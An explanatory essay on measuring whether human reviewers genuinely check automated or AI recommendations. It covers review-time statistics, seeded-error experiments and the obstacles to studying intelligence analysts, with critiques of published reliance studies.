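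At that speed, each claim in a batch takes a fifth of a second. The 1.2 seconds is a total divided by the number of claims, so it leaves open the possibility that doctors read a few files properly. A result called Markov's inequality limits how many:

**share of reviews lasting at least *T* ≤ average review time ÷ *T***

If a proper review takes at least 100 seconds, at most 1.2% of the claims can have received one, because a larger share would have raised the average review time above 1.2 seconds. An average far below the time a proper review takes is therefore strong evidence that nearly every case went without one.

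The workload supports the same conclusion without any timing data. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim.

Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) said in a later press release that the process speeds up payment for relatively low-cost procedures. The company's fact sheet says it automatically pays 94% of the claims it reviews this way, and that the technology only matches codes and doesn't use AI. In court, the company called ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

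The 94% figure describes claims that Cigna paid, and the 1.2 seconds describes claims its doctors denied, so both can be correct. The point about code-matching is a better defence, because a doctor who opens the file adds nothing if the list always gives the right answer. But Cigna's doctors were signing the denials as medical decisions, and many states require a doctor to review such claims. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who merely approved the software's output would struggle to meet the state's requirements.

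Review times cannot show how many of the denials were wrong. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that the chair of a House committee saw the high rate of successful appeals as a sign that many were wrong. However, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than those who don't. Even if every appeal succeeded, that would confirm errors in only about 5% of the denials. To estimate the overall error rate, other doctors would have to properly review a random sample of denials.

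### Setting a minimum time

An agency that wants to flag fast approvals should first write down what the check consists of. For a machine-written recommendation, it includes at least reading the text:

**minimum time = words ÷ reading speed + time to consult the required sources**

An analyst reading at 240 words a minute needs 100 seconds to read a 400-word recommendation, before opening any sources. That speed is close to the average of 238 that Brysbaert (2019) estimated for English non-fiction in *How many words do we read per minute?*, a review of 190 studies. If the check also requires her to read a 100-word passage in one cited report, she needs another 25 seconds to read it and perhaps 15 to find it, for a total of 140 seconds.

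Half of all readers are faster than average, so a threshold meant to catch only impossibly short review times should be based on a fast reader's speed. At 300 words a minute, reading the 400 words takes 80 seconds. An agency could treat approvals under 80 seconds as too fast for a full reading and ask about those between 80 and 140 seconds.

For labels on images, where reading speed doesn't apply, researchers can ask several experienced analysts to do the whole check as quickly as they can without skipping a step, and set the threshold near their fastest times. Different kinds of image need separate thresholds, because a crane truck in plain view may take three seconds to check and a half-covered vehicle three minutes. Researchers should also fix the thresholds before looking at anyone's records, or they may choose the ones that produce the result they expected.

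Educational researchers have a similar problem with students who click through a test that does not count towards their grade. Wise and Kong (2005), in *Response Time Effort*, set a threshold of 3, 5 or 10 seconds for each question, depending on its length, and treated anything faster as a guess. Their measure is easy to adapt:

**response-time effort = answers that took at least the minimum time ÷ all answers**

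If an analyst approves 200 drafts and spends at least the minimum time needed for the check on 150 of them, she scores 75%. The score means only that she had time to do the check on those 150 drafts.

Wise and Kong could test their time thresholds by checking accuracy. Students who guess are right about as often as chance predicts, and the fast answers were right about that often. This test does not work for approvals, because an analyst who approves everything without reading it is right as often as the software is.

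Hospitals use a measure closer to an analyst's review time, called alert dwell time. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, software shows a warning, and the dwell time is how long the warning stays open before the doctor dismisses it. In *Alert dwell time*, McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues (2016) calculated it for 25,965 such warnings and found a median of 8 seconds. The ten most common warnings had shorter times than warnings that had appeared only once. The shorter times could mean that doctors knew the common warnings by heart or that they had stopped reading them.

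### Why an average can hide fast approvals

Suppose four reviewers clear 960 recommendations in an eight-hour day, which gives them an average of 120 seconds for each. If each recommendation is 400 words long and takes 100 seconds to read, a manager might conclude that the reviewers are reading everything.

But the same total fits very different days:

| How the reviewers spend the day | Average | Median | Items under 100 seconds |
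|---|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds on every item | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 0% |
| 10 seconds on half the items, 230 on the other half | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | 50% |
| 60 seconds on nine items in ten, 660 on the tenth | 120 seconds | 60 seconds | 90% |

In the second row, reviewers approve 480 items in 10 seconds each, long enough to read about 40 words. The median doesn't show this because it falls halfway between the two equal groups. Markov's inequality doesn't show it either, because when the average is above the minimum, the inequality doesn't limit how many reviews could have been long enough.

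A study should publish the full distribution of review times, preferably as a histogram for each reviewer, along with the share of decisions made in less than the minimum time. It should also show how review times change over the day. If a reviewer's 10-second approvals all come in the last hour, tiredness or a quota is a likely cause. If they are spread evenly through the day but mostly concern routine items, she may reasonably be saving her time for the difficult ones.

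### How review times mislead

A careful analyst can still have a short review time. Someone who has identified missile launchers for ten years may correctly recognise one in two seconds. An analyst may also have read the underlying reports that morning, on paper or in another program, and need only check that the draft agrees with them. Logs from the other systems she uses can show some of this earlier reading, and a short interview can reveal more.

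Recorded time can just as easily overstate how long someone spent reviewing. The longest dwell time in McDaniel and colleagues' data was 4,913 seconds, or about 82 minutes, and it is hard to believe anyone spent that long reading a warning about two drugs. If an analyst leaves the window open while she is at lunch, the clock keeps running. Software can pause the clock when she switches to another window, but this would also exclude time she spends checking a source there. It can also pause the clock when she stops using the mouse and keyboard, but this would exclude time she spends reading a long paragraph without scrolling.

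Batch approval can also distort review times. If an analyst reads ten drafts and then approves them all together, a log that measures the time between approvals will record one long review followed by nine that took almost no time. Researchers need to know when each draft was on her screen as well as when she approved it.

People also change their pace when they know someone is timing them. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared, which could only encourage speed. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that digital platforms which reward speed can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain. A minimum time creates the opposite incentive. If an agency tells reviewers that it will question any approval under 100 seconds, some will open the draft, answer an email and approve it at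 105. A spike in the histogram just above the threshold is a sign that reviewers are doing this. That risk is a good reason to use the times for research and keep them out of performance reviews.

### Whether more time improves reliance

An agency that finds many fast approvals may want to slow its analysts down. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether extra time helps people resist wrong advice. Online participants saw an AI's prediction and had 10 to 25 seconds per case to predict whether a student would pass a course. They rejected more of the AI's wrong predictions when they had more time. But the participants had everything they needed on one screen, so an analyst who has to search a file might gain nothing from another 15 seconds.

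Forced waiting has weaker support. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants had to wait 30 seconds before they could see the AI's recommendation. Overreliance fell, but the researchers pooled these participants with others who had to give a first answer or ask for the advice, so the fall cannot be credited to waiting alone. Participants also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so analysts may look for ways around them.

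Time pressure also affects people differently. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) gave participants logic puzzles with several forms of AI assistance. Participants who tended to overrely on the AI used the assistance differently from the others, and time pressure changed which forms were most useful. A single waiting period for a whole office could therefore help some analysts and only delay others.

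An agency can test a delay on its own staff by having the software keep the approval button inactive for 100 seconds on a random half of the drafts. If analysts correct more errors in those drafts without rejecting more correct statements, the delay is working. If they approve just as many errors after the delay, lack of time was not the problem.

### Comparing fast and slow approvals

Researchers can determine whether fast approvals are careless by checking whether they contain more missed errors than slow ones. Naturally occurring errors make this comparison difficult because analysts spend longer on hard cases, which also contain more errors. Slow approvals could then look worse even if the extra time was well spent. Researchers can avoid this by planting known errors at random, so that easy and hard drafts are equally likely to contain a planted error.

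Suppose they plant one error in each of 48 of the 960 recommendations (5%), and the reviewers again spend 10 seconds on half the items and 230 seconds on the rest.

| | Approved in about 10 seconds | Reviewed for about 230 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 480 | 480 |
| Items with a planted error | 24 | 24 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 18 |
| Items approved without correction | 480 | 462 |
| Share of those with a planted error | 5.0% | 1.3% |

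The fast approvals contained errors at exactly the rate at which the researchers had planted them, as expected if reviewers approved those items without looking at them. Wise and Kong similarly found that fast answers scored at chance level. The slower reviews removed three quarters of the errors. The error rates of the fast and slow approvals differ by 3.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points at this sample size, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

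If only 2 of the 480 fast approvals had contained a planted error, that would have meant reviewers were noticing most errors at a glance and slowing down to deal with them. Ten seconds would then have been enough for the fast approvals, and a 100-second minimum would have added 12 hours of reviewing a day to catch at most two more errors.

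## Getting access to cleared analysts and publishing the results

To test whether fast approvals of AI recommendations are careless, researchers need a set of recommendations, some with planted errors, and people who review such material for a living. University researchers can create the recommendations themselves, but they need an intelligence agency to provide the analysts and may need its permission to publish the results. Public rules explain part of the difficulty. Other obstacles are plausible, but nobody outside the agencies can say how often they stop a study.

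### Clearances, secure rooms and sponsors

ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists directives on vetting staff (ICD 704) and on the secure rooms where they handle the most sensitive material (ICD 705). Researchers without clearances can't normally work in these rooms, so they can't watch analysts use the launcher software there or install a program to record the analysts' answers. They also can't get clearances on their own, because an agency has to sponsor them.

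A clearance gives researchers access to the analysts but not permission to release the data. If the software runs on a classified network, its labels, the analysts' edits and the logs of their review times are stored there too. A table of eight counts, such as Analyst A's, reveals nothing about any particular vehicle, but an official would still have to approve its release.

### Rules on research with people

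American researchers who study people usually work under the Common Rule, a federal policy. It requires informed consent and review by an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that weighs the risks to participants. A presidential order extends similar requirements to intelligence agencies. Under section 2.10, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *Executive Order 12333*, no agency may sponsor, contract for or conduct research on human subjects except under guidelines from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and the agency must document participants' consent as those guidelines require. HHS lists the CIA and ODNI as following the Common Rule because of this order, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and NGA, as a formal signatory.

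Each agency has some freedom to decide what counts as research. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The definition excludes "authorized operational activities" that support intelligence, and each agency determines what those are. If NGA planted wrong labels among its analysts' images to decide whether they need more training, it might class the exercise as operational and never send it to a review board. A university that tested the same analysts to publish a paper would find it much harder to argue that its study was operational.

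Research involving classified information must meet further requirements. In 1995, a committee appointed by President Clinton to examine Cold War radiation experiments recommended special protections for people in secret studies. Clinton responded with a memorandum, *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (Federal Register, 1997), in which he told agencies to add protections to their rules and imposed some directly.

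| Requirement for classified research | Effect on a study of the launcher software |
|---|---|
| No waiver of informed consent | Analysts must agree to take part, even if the risk is trivial |
| Participants learn that the project is classified and, with narrow exceptions, which agency sponsors it | Researchers can't disguise the study as routine work |
| No expedited review | Even a low-risk study goes through full review |
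| The review board has a cleared member from outside government | Somebody has to find one |
| A board member who objects can appeal to the agency's head and then to the White House science office | One dissenter can delay the study |
| The agency's head personally approves each project | A test of 20 analysts needs a decision from the top |
| The government publishes yearly totals of projects and participants | The study adds to a public count, which does not have to give its subject |

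It is less clear how widely agencies apply the memorandum today. The Energy Department's lawyers concluded in June 2015 that it was still in effect and bound the department and its contractors, according to the department's *Notice of Intent to Develop Notice 443.1*. The department issued its own rules in January 2016. *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a department memo saying that almost all of the department's classified research on people was for other federal sponsors. The Defense Department has a separate instruction on such research. The lawyers' conclusion does not settle how other agencies, such as the CIA, interpret the memorandum.

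The memorandum defines classified human research as research involving classified information. A study that gives cleared analysts an unclassified task therefore falls outside this definition, provided nothing else about the study is classified. The study must still follow the ordinary Common Rule, but it does not need a cleared outsider on the review board or the agency head's personal approval.

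### Prepublication review

Anyone who has had access to classified intelligence may have to show a manuscript to an agency before publishing it. The current directive, ICD 711, dates from July 2024, and ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews* (2025) reprints it with a later explanation. The directive covers current and former staff's personal work, including scholarly papers. It applies before they share the work with any co-author, editor or peer reviewer who lacks the necessary access, so an agency scientist who writes with two professors may need a review before the professors see her draft.

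Under the explanatory memo, authors need not submit material if no reasonable, informed intelligence professional would think it contained or came from classified intelligence. A paper on how analysts judged stock photographs might be exempt, but the authors remain responsible if they are wrong, and the memo allows them to submit it anyway to be safe.

Agencies are supposed to finish reviewing an article within 30 business days, or a book within 90. If another agency has to look at an article, it should answer within 15 business days. An author whose article is refused has 60 business days to appeal, and the agency should decide the appeal within 30. If everyone met these targets, an article that was refused and then cleared on an immediate appeal would take about 12 weeks.

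ICD 711 does not cover papers that staff write as part of their jobs, but agencies review those too. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Prepublication Review* describes its process for both official and unofficial work. Current staff must submit their work on a classified network, and the agency gives official products priority. It estimates up to 15 business days for a short unofficial article and 30 to 90 for something long or complex, and warns that staff shortages can lengthen the wait. An older ODNI policy, described in FAS's *ODNI Requires Pre-Publication Review of All Public Information*, also required ODNI staff to submit both official and unofficial material.

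Reviewers mainly look for classified information, but they may also ask an author to remove sensitive unclassified material. ICD 711 requires reviews to be free of political or policy bias. The Brennan Center's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* (2024) reports that flaws in the process often bar, delay or deter publication, and that the new directive fixes only some of those flaws. Deterrence is the hardest of these effects to measure, because a researcher who expects trouble may never start the paper.

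### Small offices and unwelcome findings

The remaining obstacles follow from how agencies work, but there is much less public evidence of their effect on research.

An agency may have only a few people who specialise in one country's missile launchers. A study that needs 32 analysts for 90 minutes each takes 48 hours of working time, which a large agency can spare more easily than a small office in a crisis. Small numbers also make it harder to protect identities. A paper that gives participants' ages, ranks and specialities may let colleagues or a foreign service identify one of them, even without names.

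An agency also has reasons to keep a bad result to itself. If a study found that analysts accept 60% of the launcher software's mistakes, an adversary who could fool the software would know that doing so usually fools the analyst too. The result might also embarrass the managers who bought the software. Mandel and Barnes gave officials' fear of a scorecard as one possible reason agencies seldom track their forecasts. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argued that firings and revoked clearances are teaching US intelligence staff to keep silent. Some staff might plausibly hesitate to publish a critical study for that reason, but this isn't evidence that anybody has withheld one.

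Agencies may well have unpublished internal studies of reliance, and the published ones may not be typical. Suppose five offices run the same test, and their analysts miss 20%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 70% of planted errors. The average is 46%, but if only the two best offices publish, the published average is 25%, even though both papers are accurate. Readers of the published studies cannot tell whether this bias exists or how large it is. Selective publication could also make analysts look worse than they are, if an agency publishes a poor result to win money for training.

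### Routes that have produced open research

Some research avoids these obstacles by using only unclassified material from the start. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), part of ODNI, has paid university teams to work on problems such as forecasting and let them publish. Its best-known forecasting tournament, from 2011 to 2015, relied largely on volunteers from the public, so it produced a lot of open data but much less about analysts. The future of this route is uncertain. In July, DiMolfetta (2026) reported an announced 30% cut to ODNI staff in *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*, but the cut does not show what has happened to IARPA's programmes.

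Agencies can also ask outsiders to review what is already known. At ODNI's request, a committee of the US National Academies published a research agenda for intelligence analysis in 2019. Such committees can question officials and recommend experiments, but they don't usually run the experiments themselves. This one also finished its work before today's language models existed.

Dorton and Harper interviewed intelligence professionals about past incidents, so they did not need access to the systems themselves. To run an experiment, researchers need an unclassified task that cleared staff can do.

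Canada's defence research agency has repeatedly gained access to analysts and published the results. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 analysts from across the Canadian government. The agency's own ethics committee approved the study. The researchers sent out anonymous survey links and asked about the populations of large cities, which are known and not secret. Analysts could take part during or outside working hours and received a certificate instead of pay. The questions and data are public. Despite these precautions, the paper reports that 1% of participants were junior non-commissioned members, which in a sample of 70 is one person, who could be identifiable as a result.

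The analysts answered 20 true-or-false questions, saying how confident they were in each answer, and gave 20 ranges that they were 90% sure contained the right figure. They did this before and after the course, which takes three or four hours. At first their ranges were much too narrow, and the course improved them. But they started out underconfident on the true-or-false questions and became more so. Averaged over both tasks, their overconfidence fell from 21 percentage points to 1. That average overstates how well calibrated they were, because their underconfidence on the true-or-false questions offset the overconfidence remaining in their ranges.

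Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered analysts' confidence rather than teaching them to recognise when they were right. The study had no untrained comparison group, but a general improvement would not easily explain the opposite results on the two tasks. This matters for AI because Patton found that people use automation more when they trust it more than they trust themselves. A course that makes analysts doubt their own answers could lead them to accept more of the launcher software's labels, including wrong ones. Kelly and Mandel's paper appeared in 2024, so researchers planning a similar study would need to ask whether the agency still supports such work.

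In the United States, the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences (LAS) at North Carolina State University brings government staff together with academics and companies. Its eight-week summer programme had 27 participants from the three groups, according to NC State. Around March 2026, the university announced that Kimberly Sachs, the lab's new director, would lead the lab's government personnel and expand its research partnerships (NC State, 2026).

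### Thirty-two analysts and 2,544 judgments

LAS recruited the participants for one of the few published experiments with working US analysts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a half-hour lesson helped 32 analysts tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. Gerstner works at the NSA, and the other researchers are at Northwestern University. Northwestern judged the study exempt from full ethics review, but participants still gave informed consent. The paper does not state whether the participants held clearances, though most US intelligence analysts do.

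Each analyst judged 40 images, attended the lesson by video link and then judged 40 more. The lesson pointed out telltale faults, such as malformed hands, waxy skin and shadows that fall the wrong way. Kamali and colleagues had planned on 50 images before the lesson and 50 after, but technical difficulties on a secure server forced them to cut the number before they started. They collected 2,544 usable judgments.

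The images came in two sets, A and B. Half the analysts saw A before the lesson and B after it, and the others saw them in the opposite order. This is called counterbalancing. If everyone had seen A first and B had been easier, accuracy would have risen even if the lesson had no effect.

Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, with a 95% interval of 2.7 to 15.4 points. Their own table of results, however, implies a smaller gain:

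| | Before the lesson | After the lesson | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% (A-first group) | 78% (B-first group) | 6 points |
| Set B | 68% (B-first group) | 73% (A-first group) | 5 points |

The B-first group improved by 10 points, from 68% to 78%, and the A-first group by 1 point, from 72% to 73%. The reported 9 points is the difference between these improvements. Both groups had the lesson, so the difference cannot be the lesson's effect. It arose mostly because the B-first group moved from the harder set to the easier one, while the A-first group did the reverse.

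Comparing each set with itself gives an average gain of about 5.5 points, with an interval of roughly 2 to 9. Kamali and colleagues also divided the analysts into three groups of about equal size by their experience of digital forensics, and the groups gained 9.2, 5.4 and 2.0 points. Those gains also average about 5.5 points, and they could not average 9.

The correction also changes which images showed the larger gain in accuracy. Kamali and colleagues attribute most of the gain to real photographs, where they report a rise of 14.2 points. In a like-for-like comparison, accuracy rose by about 3 points on real photographs and 8 on AI-generated ones. The 3-point rise is well within the range of chance. There is still no sign that the lesson made analysts reject genuine pictures, as earlier training sometimes had. Kamali and colleagues had registered their analysis in advance, which prevents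 researchers from picking the best-looking result but can't guarantee that the chosen calculation measures the right thing.

Some of the 5.5 points may also come from practice. Everyone had the lesson halfway through, after judging 40 images and before starting the second set. Counterbalancing controls for differences between the sets but not for changes over time. Adding a group that heard an unrelated talk instead of the lesson would separate the effect of the lesson from the effect of practice.

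The experiment measured how well analysts detected fakes without advice from an AI, so it cannot show how far they would rely on an AI detector or whether they would notice its mistakes. Researchers could calculate RAIR and RSR by turning it into a judge-advisor experiment, with a detector's verdicts as the advice.

The data were also old by the time the paper came out in 2026. The analysts took part in 2024 and judged images from the generators of that time. Prepublication review is unlikely to explain all of the delay. The paper opens with an incident from December 2025, so its authors were still writing more than a year after the experiment. A two-year-old result about spotting waxy skin may be of little use to an agency in assessing the images its analysts now receive.

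### What 32 people can support

As with seeded drafts, many judgments from the same analysts contain less information than the same number from different people. Researchers can allow for this with *r*, the correlation between judgments from the same person:

**equivalent independent judgments = judgments ÷ [1 + (judgments per person − 1) × r]**

Assuming a modest *r* of 0.05 and about 80 judgments per analyst, the divisor is 4.95, so the 2,544 judgments are equivalent to about 515 independent ones. An average accuracy of 72% then has a margin of error of about 4 points, instead of the 2 points it would have if all the judgments were independent.

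Showing the same analysts more images helps little. If each analyst saw 160 images, the total number of observations would double, but the equivalent number of independent observations would rise only to about 570 and could not exceed 640 however many images they saw. Recruiting 64 analysts for 80 images each would raise it to about 1,030.

Repeated measures help a small study detect a change. The researchers tested each analyst before and after training, which removed differences in general skill from the comparison and gave a margin of error of about 3 points. If they had instead trained 16 analysts, left the other 16 untrained and had everyone judge 80 images, the margin would have been about 8 points with the same number of people and images, because one group might contain better judges. A gain of 5.5 points could then easily be chance.

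That advantage largely disappears when researchers compare one kind of analyst with another. Analysts with no forensic experience gained 9.2 points, and those with more than a year gained 2.0. This difference of 7.2 points is too uncertain to show that beginners benefit most, because each group had only about ten people and the margin of error is about 8 points. The beginners also started with the lowest scores, so they had more room to improve and their scores were more likely to rise by chance alone. Kamali and colleagues rightly call these comparisons exploratory.

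Dividing the images into small groups also causes problems. The paper reports that accuracy on portraits rose by 39.8 points from an average of 69.3%, which would take it to 109%. The 39.8 points come from the same calculation as the 9 points, and probably show that one set had much harder portraits than the other.

A study of reliance has even less usable data, because only some judgments are informative. Suppose 32 analysts each judge 80 of the launcher images and behave like Analyst A. Each would have about 11 cases in which the analyst was right and the software was wrong. With the same *r*, the group's RSR of 57% would have a margin of about 6 points, which is small enough to show that the agency's analysts give up a large share of their right answers. The margin would be about 11 points for ten trainees and about 16 for the difference between ten trainees and ten veterans. To find out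 whether experience protects analysts from wrong labels, an agency would need several times as many people, perhaps by pooling results from several offices that agree to run the same test.

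## Testing students, cadets and online workers in place of analysts

Most researchers who study reliance on AI test substitutes for analysts, such as students, cadets or people who do small online tasks for pay. These participants are cheap and easy to recruit, and no agency has to clear their answers for publication. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested lay people or online workers. The 22 studies averaged about 309 participants, almost ten times as many as Kamali and colleagues' experiment with working analysts. Researchers in only about half of the studies acknowledged that their choice of people or tasks limited their conclusions.

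A large sample of stand-ins gives a precise estimate for that group, but the estimate may not hold for analysts. The few direct comparisons of security professionals with other people have produced conflicting results.

### Who did the "analyst" tasks

A study's title may describe the task rather than the people who did it. In *The Role of Trust and Automation in an Intelligence Analyst Decisional Guidance Paradigm* (Hoye, Caylor and colleagues, 2018), 458 people did three simulated intelligence tasks, guided by an automated aid that annotated language in one of three ways. They appear in the abstract only as "participants". Readers can't assume from the title that they were analysts, because a study of 458 working analysts would be fourteen times the size of Kamali and colleagues'.

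Hoye and colleagues found that people who trusted the aid more also performed better, with no significant difference between the three kinds of annotation. This result doesn't show whether people who trusted the aid more also relied on it more. They may have followed good guidance more often, or people who found the tasks easy may have partly credited the aid.

Other researchers openly use stand-ins for analysts. *Truth, Lies, and Data*, a study of how human analysts and credibility-rating software might work together, had online workers answer questions about an invented relief operation. Half of them saw the software's ratings.

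Hood's monograph for the US National Intelligence University, *The Devil You Don't Know* (2023), replaced both the analysts and their task. In two experiments, 260 online workers played film executives who received an AI's recommendation and decided whether to produce invented films. Hood meant this to resemble an analyst's decision to accept or reject an intelligence product. To create "experts", he gave some participants tips that helped them on a short test and gave the others tips that didn't. In the first experiment, participants given the helpful tips then rated their own expertise at 5.14 on average, and the others rated theirs at 1.60.

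The "non-experts" accepted more recommendations when the AI changed its format after the practice round, for example from words to percentages. The change affected the "experts" much less. But the useful tips had not taught anyone how to choose a film, so the experiments compared people who felt expert with people who did not. Hood warns that people who only feel expert may not think as real experts do.

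### Imagery analysts counting cars

Hood also recruited more relevant participants, 75 analysts with a background in imagery. The 47 who finished had eight years' experience on average. They counted four-door cars in four blurred satellite images, each shown with an AI's count. Some saw only that count, while others saw the output of six models, with statistics for working out which model fitted best. The AI was fictitious, and its counts varied at random around the correct number.

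Analysts with the fuller display miscounted by 3.9 cars on average, compared with 6.1 for the others. They also said they had relied on the AI slightly less, although that difference could be chance (*p* = 0.06). Hood found no significant difference between the groups in how far their counts were from the AI's.

That measure mixes reliance with skill. Because the AI's counts were scattered around the truth, people who ignored them would usually end up closer to them if they counted well than if they counted badly. The more accurate group should therefore have been closer to the AI's counts even if it relied on them no more than the other group did, so the lack of a difference could hide a fall in reliance. Asking participants for their own count before showing them the AI's would have separated reliance from skill.

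In another experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at NGA looked for errors in documents. Hood let half of them choose between the simple and the fuller display. Of those given a choice, 89% finished the study, compared with 45% of the others. Online workers earning a fee might have finished even without a choice. The dropouts make the accuracy results hard to interpret, because the 28 people who finished without a choice may have been unusually diligent.

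### Security professionals who discounted advice

In Experiment 4 of *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 70 US national security professionals and 301 online workers answered the same questions and received the same advice. They estimated a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a North American or EU government imposing sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of that year, and Britain formally starting to leave the EU before July 2017. After answering each question, participants saw the advice, a number that the researchers attributed either to an algorithm or to other people, and then answered again.

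The online workers had a higher weight of advice (WOA) when they believed the advice came from an algorithm. The professionals showed no such preference and gave little weight to advice from either source. Their WOA was below the usual 0.3 or so, and the overall gap between the two groups was about 0.6 standard deviations. A study of online workers alone would have suggested that calling advice algorithmic makes people follow it more, which was not true of the professionals.

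Logg and colleagues also compared the accuracy of the final forecasts. They used the doubled version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2 and gives 0.5 to someone who always answers 50%. The professionals and the online workers scored about the same when the advice seemed to come from people, but the professionals scored worse when it seemed to come from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues concluded that the professionals were less accurate because they had ignored good advice.

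The evidence that the experts took less advice is stronger than the evidence that this made them less accurate. Logg and colleagues set out to provide high-quality advice, but events made one of the three forecasts they gave as advice very poor.

| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla deliveries | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| Cyber sanctions | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
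| Britain starting to leave the EU | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice had an average score of 0.68, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A professional who first gave the sanctions a 30% chance and then moved halfway to the advice would have lowered her forecast to 21% and worsened her score from 0.98 to 1.25. Anyone who started above 12% did better on that question by ignoring the advice, so any benefit from following it must have come mainly from the other two questions. With only three events, one different outcome could have changed which group appeared to do better.

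The groups also differed in sex and age. A government employee recruited the professionals by sending the survey to email lists about national security. The 70 who responded were 46 years old on average, and 67 of them were men. The online workers were 39 on average, and about half were women. Most of the professionals worked for the government or its contractors, but Logg and colleagues do not say how many analysed intelligence. Participants never learned how good the advice had been, so the experiment cannot show whether the professionals would have listened to a system with a proven record.

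### Larger biases, or the same ones

Two other comparisons, neither involving AI, tested whether professionals share the biases researchers find in the public. Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2013), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave students, other adults and US intelligence agents 30 problems about risk. Jarrett (2013), in *Intelligence agents more prone to irrational decision making than students*, describes one of the problems, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, participants choose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everyone. In the other, they choose between 400 certain deaths and a two-thirds chance that all 600 die.

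The two versions offer the same outcomes, so people who take the certain option in the first and gamble in the second are responding to the wording. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The agents showed a larger framing effect than the students and were more confident in their choices. The other adults were generally about as biased as the students.

Analysts using launcher software might likewise react more strongly than students to whether it is described as "right 80% of the time" or "wrong 20% of the time", although the two mean the same. A student sample would then show the correct direction of the effect but understate its size. This is only a possibility, partly because few of the 36 agents can have been analysts. According to Jarrett, 77% were special agents and 16% were administrative staff.

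Reyna and colleagues attribute the agents' bias to experience, which teaches people to act on the general meaning of a problem instead of its exact details. They tested this explanation with an experimental manipulation, which made the students as biased as the agents. Researchers who know why analysts differ from students may therefore be able to make students behave like analysts, although two groups can behave alike for different reasons.

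Friedman (2025) studied overconfidence in a much larger sample. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports more than 60,000 probability judgments from 1,894 national security officials at four military education programmes. About three quarters of the officials were serving military personnel. Most questions were about facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time.

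Friedman also had results from 775 online workers who had taken one of the surveys.

| Stated probability | Share that were true, officials | Share that were true, online workers |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% |

The officials' figures combine many surveys, so differences in the questions may explain the gap in the second row. Overall, the two groups were about equally overconfident, and the online workers would have been reasonable stand-ins for the officials.

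Neither group is necessarily a good guide to what analysts write at work. Mandel and Barnes found that the forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports were underconfident. Those analysts were writing for government readers, whereas Friedman's officials were answering 30 to 40 questions in one sitting. The same person might answer more boldly in a survey than in a report with her office's name on it. Testing professionals instead of stand-ins doesn't remove that problem if the task is still a survey.

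### Crime and cybersecurity analysts at work

Two field studies from 2026 observed analysts from related professions using AI on real cases. Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, studied six analysts at the UK's National Crime Agency, who look for sexual offences that the same person may have committed. The analysts' AI tool compares a new offence with a large database and ranks the most likely links. The researchers watched the analysts work in 16 sessions at the agency's secure site and tracked their eye movements and mouse clicks.

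The tool also has a table, independent of the AI's predictions, that shows which behaviours two or more crimes have in common. The analysts opened it 279 times, usually to compare one suggested crime with the new one. Use varied so much among the six analysts that their average is a poor guide to how another analyst would work. One opened the table six times in three sessions, and another opened it 56 times in two.

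The analysts also noticed that one of the tool's charts displayed incorrect data. Woodhams and colleagues had not planned this error, but it worked like a seeded one, and the analysts' noticing it is better evidence of scrutiny than a count of clicks. The study would have been more informative if it had also reported how often analysts identified the right crimes. The researchers knew some of the correct answers, because they had made sure that each list of 20 contained at least one crime linked to the new offence. But with a true link in every list, analysts never saw one from which the tool had left out all the linked crimes.

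In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied a university's security operations centre, where analysts decide whether alerts are signs of a cyberattack. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts and built an AI assistant that investigates an alert and drafts a report. Six other analysts used it on 108 alerts.

| What the analyst kept from the AI's draft | Alerts | Share |
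|---|---|---|
| At least some of the text | 98 | 91% |
| The verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) | 72 | 67% |
| The recommendation | 74 | 69% |

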